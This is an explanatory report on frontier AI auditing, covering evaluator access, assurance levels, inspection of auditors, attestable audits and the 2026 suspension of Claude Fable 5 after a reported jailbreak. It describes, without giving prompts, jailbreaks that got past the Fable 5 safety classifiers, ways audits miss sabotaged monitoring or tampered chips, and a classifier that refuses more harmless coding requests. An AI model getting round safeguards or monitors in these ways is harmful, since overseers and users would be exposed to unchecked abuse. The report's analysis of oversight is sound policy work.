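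Companies also decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the narrower scope and the shorter time, so readers can discount its results accordingly. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

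Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A legal right to enough time and access would help both paid and unpaid auditors. The November recommendations would give IVOs a right to sufficient access to the models. Such a right would probably do more for the independence of an organisation like METR than any rule about fees.

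### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some developers now offer outsiders far more access. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the first arrangement of its kind. Arrangements between Anthropic and METR, and between OpenAI and four organisations, followed later that autumn.

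Embedded evaluators can look through internal systems and talk to staff, so they are more likely to find evidence that a company would not have thought to send them. They also do not have to fit their work into the few days before a release. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, under a business relationship with another part of Anthropic. An unfavourable report could make those tools harder to sell. The two companies' press releases did not mention the conflict, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

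Under AB 1405, Accenture would have to assess whether this relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. If so, it could not carry out a covered audit of Anthropic as a registered auditor. But the rule does not apply yet, and it may not cover an embedded evaluator who studies a model's behaviour without judging compliance with state law.

SB 813 raises another difficulty for embedded evaluators because its criteria for IVOs include having "no operational or management dependence" on the company they assess. An evaluator who uses the company's desks and computers depends on it in at least an everyday sense, and the agency will have to decide whether the criterion rules that out. The September order asked the experts to consider requiring large frontier developers to host designated IVOs. Any such law should specify who can end a placement, because an evaluator whom the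 company could remove would feel the same soft pressure that Saurous described.

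## The proposal for frontier AI auditing: assurance levels and inspection of auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed how deeply an auditor should examine an AI company and who should check the auditor's work, neither of which California's laws settle. They define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and judging its systems and practices against outside standards. Both tasks require deep access to information that outsiders cannot normally see.

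Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably be among the auditors if governments adopted the plan. These co-authors have both experience of auditing and a stake in the proposal.

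### Auditing the whole company

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can still mislead. For example, a company may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its model exposed. A thief who copied the model could then run it without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

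The auditor would examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. A company that can account for all its chips has little room to hide a large training run, because such a run uses a great deal of computing power. Knowing who approves a release, and what pressure they are under, helps the auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents.

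### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits could examine all of this, so the proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), a measure of how much confidence an audit supports. The last column gives the January 2026 estimates.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What could go unnoticed | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks, in several versions and with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already |
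| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems for months, with some access to model internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Faults outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, document, decision or relevant employee, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered chips | Possibly early 2027 |
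| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness, but a company that lies skilfully could pass either. Some professions would not call AAL-1 an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first reviews at AAL-1. In a review like that one, a company that wanted to mislead the reviewer could give false details in its answers.

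The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

The proposal's date for AAL-2 has now passed. The access that Anthropic granted six METR employees in October 2026 resembles AAL-2, but an audit at that level must also verify most or all of the company's safety case and test whether staff follow its policies. The proposal's dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed heavy investment in new monitoring tools. In January, the proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It included AAL-4 partly because the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

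### One claim audited at AAL-1 and AAL-2

Suppose a company sells 12 products built on the same model. It claims that in each, a filter blocks at least 98 per cent of requests for help attacking water-treatment plants.

An AAL-1 auditor has three weeks and access to the main product. She writes 1,000 attack requests that the company has never seen, and the filter blocks 991 of them. With the filter off, the model helps with 600, so the filter prevents most of the harmful answers. The company states in a document that the filter runs in all 12 products. She may conclude that the filter blocked 99.1 per cent of her requests in the main product and that she found no evidence against the company's claim about all 12, but she has to add that she relied on the company's word for the other 11.

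An AAL-2 auditor with four months repeats some of the company's tests and gets the same results. He compares statistical patterns in the model's answers to confirm that customers are using the model he is testing. He then tests four products chosen at random, and all four pass.

In an interview, however, an engineer mentions that customers had complained about false alarms from the filter on a fifth product, which processes documents in bulk. The change log shows that staff relaxed the filter in June. The auditor sends the product 500 attack requests, and the filter blocks only 440, or 88 per cent. The company's release checklist required a new test after the change, but a manager had ticked the box without running one.

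This auditor can conclude that the claim held in the four sampled products, that it is false for the bulk product, and that the company broke its own release rule. He can't draw a firm conclusion about the other seven products. His random sample had a one-in-three chance of including the bulk product, so he might have missed the problem without the interview. If managers had told the engineer to keep quiet and altered the log, the auditor probably would have missed it.

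### How findings lapse

The first auditor's finding would hold only while the main product kept the same model and filter settings. After a significant change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until someone had reviewed it. This rule resembles the Evidence Validity Register, but here an outsider, not the developer, decides what still holds. Brundage and colleagues divide the checking according to how quickly things change:

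- *Periodic reviews*, once or twice a year, cover slow-changing matters such as governance, security and safety culture.
- *Event-triggered reviews* follow a training run, a release or a serious incident.
- *Continuous automated monitoring* covers what changes fastest, such as filter settings and the behaviour of the public service.

In the example, automated monitoring could have detected the relaxed filter on the day staff changed it. The alert would have triggered a review in which an auditor sent the product new attack requests. At the next periodic review, auditors would have asked how a manager could tick the box without running a test.

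Nobody has agreed how large a change must be before a finding lapses. If the threshold is too low, a company that updates its products weekly will rarely have a valid finding, and if it is too high, the June change goes unreviewed. Under the proposal, companies would announce changes in advance and auditors would avoid overreacting to them. The proposal also suggests a public website showing each company's auditor and latest conclusions. The water utility in the earlier example could have learned from such a site that a finding it relied on had lapsed.

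### How the accounting oversight board inspects auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, supervises the PCAOB.

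The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2019, 71 per cent of the audits it selected at the annually inspected firms were chosen for their risk, 22 per cent at random and 7 per cent to study particular topics, according to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body. Inspectors read parts of the working papers, where the auditors recorded their evidence and reasoning. The law also requires the PCAOB to evaluate the firm's quality control and allows it to examine audits that are the subject of lawsuits (OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*).

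A firm receives a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to dispute it. After the PCAOB approves the final version, the firm can ask the SEC to review the findings before the public sees them. Part I.A of the report contains the most serious findings, which are cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In September 2026 it published further parts of two old reports because problems remained after that deadline (PCAOB (2026)).

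The PCAOB can also punish firms and individual accountants. In 2025 it brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports that the PCAOB imposed 98 per cent of those penalties before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July.

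The test in Part I.A would suit AI well, because an inspector can judge whether an auditor had enough evidence without knowing whether the model is safe. If the AAL-1 auditor had declared all 12 products safe, an inspector could have seen from her file that she had tested only one. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access.

### What the deficiency rates leave out

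The *deficiency rate* is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found much lower rates than the year before, as Jha (2026) reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*:

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
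| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These figures do not measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. They also do not measure how many companies published false accounts, because an auditor can reach the right opinion with too little evidence. The PCAOB warns in its *2026 inspections procedures* that an inspection report is not a balanced report card and gives no assurance that the rest of a firm's work is sound.

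The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. The law blog post *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance explains the improvement at the four largest firms. It suggests that the PCAOB's new members or the SEC may have removed some findings, and notes that the four firms' reports bore the same date in 2025 but dates up to nine weeks apart in 2026. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential.

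The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the inspectors may have chosen different kinds of audits. Rates also fell sharply at small firms, which weakens the suspicion that the PCAOB was protecting only politically powerful firms. However, the PCAOB may have become more lenient with firms of all sizes. In October its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said it was still working to identify the causes.

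An AI inspectorate would have even more trouble with such rates. If six developers each had one audit a year, a single deficient audit would move the rate by 17 percentage points. The inspectorate would do better to publish what it found in each audit.

### The PCAOB's present standing

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members. Canadian Accountant reported that the board's budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent. In August 2026 the board planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

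The PCAOB is still active. In November it set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*) and approved a strategy up to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' quality control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). He would also use the firms' own assessments to decide which audits need scrutiny, which he says could allow more inspections (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). But inspectors would depend on the firms to identify their own weaknesses, much as the FAA depended on Boeing to identify what was new in the 737 MAX.

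Brundage and colleagues anticipate that a government might try to control an AI inspectorate. They propose that several governments appoint and remove its members, that its funding come from varied sources, and that many of its members come from outside the AI and auditing industries. This would make it harder for one government to replace the leadership. It would also make the body harder to create, because governments would have to agree on who may see their companies' secrets.

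### Attestable audits

Technology might reduce the need to trust the auditor, the developer or both. An *attestable audit* proves that a stated test ran on a stated system without revealing the system. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a version for secret software that could also work for a model's weights. For weights, it would work roughly as follows:

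1. The auditor publishes the testing program, so anyone can compute its digital fingerprint.
2. The developer loads the program and the secret model into the sealed environment.
3. The program computes the model's fingerprint, runs the test and records the result.
4. The chip signs a certificate containing both fingerprints, the test settings and the result.
5. A customer checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with the published one. The customer also asks the computer running the live model for a signed fingerprint, which should match the one on the certificate.

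The method would therefore stop a developer from testing a safe model and selling a different one, as PIP did with its implants. Imamura has demonstrated it only on a small scale, by running a security checker on ordinary computer code. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI safety benchmarks. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have helped test a related system on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

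The certificate proves that a test ran but doesn't show whether the test was good. The 97 per cent from the water-plant company's faulty grader could have received a valid certificate. A developer could also run many tests and publish only the favourable results, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which tests they require.

The method depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret. Anyone who extracted the key could sign a certificate for a test that never took place, and every check in step 5 would still succeed. The developer may be the most likely forger, since it benefits from good results and may keep the machine in its own building. Imamura's proof assumes the hardware is secure and does not cover physical attacks on it.

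If a key leaks, the chip's manufacturer can revoke it, so that customers reject anything signed with it. But customers could tell genuine old certificates from forged ones only if a reliable time stamp showed that a certificate existed before anyone could have obtained the key. Without one, the developer would have to repeat the tests on other hardware, which is possible only if it kept the exact model. A flaw in a popular chip could cast doubt on certificates from many developers at once, as happened with Infineon's chips.

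### Three objections

One objection is that audits would turn into checklists, which companies may work to satisfy instead of making their systems safer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing has this problem. They would keep the goals fixed but let auditors choose their own tests, hide the questions from the company and widen an audit when something looks wrong. But audits are harder to compare when auditors choose their own tests, and a company could look for an auditor who chooses easy ones. Their reply is convincing only if an inspectorate repeats some of the audits.

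There may also be too few experts, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. The proposal would combine large professional firms with specialists, train academics, and let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in it. Money is probably a smaller obstacle, because AAL-2 audits of six developers would cost about $6 million a year at the low end of the estimate. A shortage of experts could make a legal audit requirement unworkable, as the EU found with medical devices. The proposal therefore calls for regular public figures on how many audits the field can handle, because requiring more would encourage auditors to audit less thoroughly.

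The third objection is that auditors could leak secrets, including the model itself. The proposed safeguards are monitored computers, work on the company's premises, penalties for leaks, and dividing the audit so that few people see everything. Companies planning a merger already share secrets in similar ways. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

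These measures protect secrets from the auditor's mistakes, but they do not help readers check the auditor's reasoning. The company's directors, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. That summary could leave out as much as Anthropic's redactions removed from METR's November assessment. Stating the assurance level would at least let readers know how much the auditor had been able to see.

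## Claude Fable 5: a tested model suspended after a government order

An auditor under Brundage and colleagues' plan could declare a finding lapsed but could not take the model off the market. In June 2026 the American government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order, and the company shut the model off for everyone. It stayed off for 19 days. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, but there was no certificate to withdraw, and no published standard specified what would justify such an order or end it.

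### Testing before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is called universal if it unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks and narrow if it unlocks only a few.

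Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the Fable 5 model card, which reported that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic had also warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

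A week before the release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The framework was not due until 1 August, well after Anthropic released Fable 5. Even so, the government told the company that the release would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

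It is unclear whether the government approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it did, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says only that Anthropic announced the release date several times and the government did not object. Officials appear to have accused Anthropic of going ahead without explicit approval, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. A signed page stating what the government had tested and concluded would have settled the question.

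### The events of 11 and 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

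The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic evidently did not withdraw the model when first asked, but the two sides dispute whether it refused to fix it.

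The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The order still allowed Americans to use them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the government mainly wanted to control who used the technology, but a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would not by itself have been a reason to restrict Mythos 5.

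### What the government knew and what others could check

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both reports can be true, because export law requires a finding of this kind and Lutnick could have made it without giving the facts behind it. A White House spokesperson told Wong (2026), in *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, that the jailbreak "was very serious" but the details were classified.

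Two other explanations have circulated. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* says no agency has confirmed this. Either account, if true, would be a reason to guard Mythos closely, but neither shows how badly Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

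Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the Amazon report. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution.

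Two outside experts support part of this account. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Willison (2026) quotes an interview in which she said that Anthropic is not paying her. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. Their views are good evidence that the report described modest abilities, but they are not an independent repeat of Anthropic's tests on the weaker models, and neither expert is reported to have seen the classified details.

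### A stricter classifier

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9 per cent, which would mean up to ten times fewer failures, but Anthropic's post does not support that figure.

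Neither figure is a good measure of protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 100 chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use for patterns of abuse. The figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop a different one.

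The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. For example, if programmers sent ten million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking one more in every 1,000 would add 10,000 refusals a day. Security staff were already complaining that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were sound, the new classifier burdened users considerably while adding little security. The government could reply that the classifier closed a route to the stronger model, which might have found much worse flaws than the ones in the report.

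The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did think that of the old safeguards, their opinion weakens the case for the original order. But the public has only Anthropic's account of this opinion, without the number of attempts or the test results. CAISI is also part of the department that imposed and lifted the controls, so it was not an independent judge of either decision.

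The government obtained commitments from Anthropic beyond the repair. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised to give early access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, provide computing power for government research and report serious jailbreaks promptly. These promises may improve future tests, but most of them have nothing to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to restore. A developer in the same position could not tell from this case whether fixing the fault would be enough to get its model restored.

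### Export law as a way to halt a model

The Commerce Department used an *is-informed letter*, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026), the department claimed two powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

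Mayer Brown considers several parts of this use of export controls new. The department had never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. The department also used a rule about particular countries to require licences for foreigners everywhere. A company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada has asked a court to strike the order down.

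Reddie points out that export controls were designed for things that cross a border. Fable 5's weights could stay on American servers while people abroad used the model. A rule written for AI services could have targeted dangerous requests or unverified users. The order instead applied by nationality, so it covered a British engineer at Anthropic but not an American criminal, who lost access only because Anthropic shut off everyone.

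The executive order's disclaimer about licensing covers only its own section on frontier models and does not limit older export laws, so the Commerce Department could require a licence without violating the order's text. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which means the order's supposedly voluntary system had in practice led to an approval.

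It is still unclear which models must go through the administration. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The executive order's classified test may settle which models are powerful enough to be covered, but it does not settle when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown.

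### The case for acting quickly

A jailbreak can spread worldwide within hours, and a government cannot undo an attack. Officials may also hold intelligence they cannot publish. The FAA waited three days for better data before grounding the 737 MAX, and a model with hundreds of millions of users could do great harm in that time. Even critics of the order accept part of this argument. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a scathing post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the White House needs the power to have a model like Fable taken offline.

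Suppose that a jailbreak has a probability *p* of being dangerous, that a dangerous one would cause harm worth *D* for each day the model stayed online, and that a shutdown costs *C* a day. A shutdown is worthwhile while:

pD > C

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* were $2 billion and *C* were $50 million. A shutdown would then make sense whenever *p* exceeded 2.5 per cent. An official with an alarming report from a credible company might reasonably put *p* at 10 per cent on the first evening. If tests the following week showed that weaker models could do the same things, *p* might fall to 1 per cent, and the official should then lift the order. This reasoning justifies an emergency order only for as long as it takes to test the claim. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". A better one would expire after perhaps 72 hours unless officials produced evidence to renew it. California's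 proposed shutdown power comes closer to this, because officials would have to lift an order once the danger passed.

### Criticism of the order

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the result is an involuntary licensing system. He says the post does not represent OpenAI's official or unofficial view. He mainly objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a licence, so officials will keep refusing licences until they have a standard. He still calls the government's security concerns serious and legitimate.

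Ball also doubts that the government has enough experts to write a good standard. He notes that officials fired a new head of CAISI within days and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Delay is also expensive, because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 19-day delay takes up about a sixth of it. Ball adds that developers improve safeguards by watching how the public uses a model, which they cannot do while it is offline.

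Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, said the order "was not well thought-out" because it stopped even British and Canadian staff at Anthropic from doing research (Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same department was letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

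Many of these critics have an interest in the outcome, since security firms want access to strong models and developers want to sell them. But a published standard would also help the government show that it was treating Anthropic like any other company. The government and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and Sacks had to deny that the order was connected to that dispute.

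### Scoring the disputed jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria, and the total sets the level. The assessor can then raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the fault soon, but cannot lower it.

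The scores below are guesses based on each side's public statements.

| Criterion | Anthropic's likely score | The government's likely score |
|---|---|---|
| *Capability gain:* how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models could do the same | High, because it opened a way to Mythos's abilities |
| *Breadth:* how many kinds of attack it works for | Low, because it found only a few simple flaws | High, because people could use it on other software |
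| *Ease of weaponisation:* how little work turns it into an attack | Medium, because the testers also had to take some steps by hand | High, because it needed little skill at prompting |
| *Discoverability:* how easily an attacker could learn it | Low at first, because the finders had not published it | High, because it was simple and soon appeared in the press |

The result depends on the first row, capability gain. Under the draft, a score of zero there ends the assessment, and the jailbreak is rated informational. With any higher score, the other three criteria would also count, and the jailbreak would probably be rated high or critical on the government's scores.

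The Amazon findings cannot settle that row because they show that the bypass let users find easy flaws, but not whether it would also have let them find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can detect. The tests Anthropic describes, in which weaker models were given Amazon's tasks, address a different question. A tester could answer the question about harder flaws by using the bypass on programs that contain them and seeing whether Fable 5 revealed them. CAISI may have done this, but the public does not know whether it has.

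The score also depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs a date, as a certificate does, and somebody has to keep checking what other models can do.

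Hayum's proposal for CNAS would make the government responsible for assessing jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants and test them on other companies' models. His criteria resemble Anthropic's, except that he also asks whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or during long tasks that the model carries out by itself. That criterion might have made officials worry more about the jailbreak the British institute found before launch than about Amazon's. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from a simple repair to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft guides the company's own response but does not set a level at which a government should step in.

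Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Anthropic does not pay for reports, but researchers do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described the scale for rating jailbreaks as a draft on 3 July, and no final version appears to have followed.

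### British access to American models

The June order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so as worded it would have required the British institute's staff to get an American licence to keep testing Fable 5. Without one, they could not have checked either side's claims about a model they had examined a few weeks earlier.

The institute's access to new models became uncertain again in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although similar American bodies had access. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies did not respond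 when ITPro asked them to confirm this. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

The institute still has some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift. The American request may only mean that the institute tests models after the Americans do, but if a company releases a model as soon as the American tests end, the British results will come too late to affect the release.

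Countries that rely on the institute's work would lose a check on American companies and on the American government. The institute's finding before Fable 5's launch shows how useful that check can be. These countries could test models after release, but by then their hospitals and banks may already be using them, and outsiders usually cannot switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. The EU can legally demand access to models sold there. A smaller country could refuse to buy a model for public services until a tester it trusts has examined it, though a company might decide that such a small market is not worth the delay.

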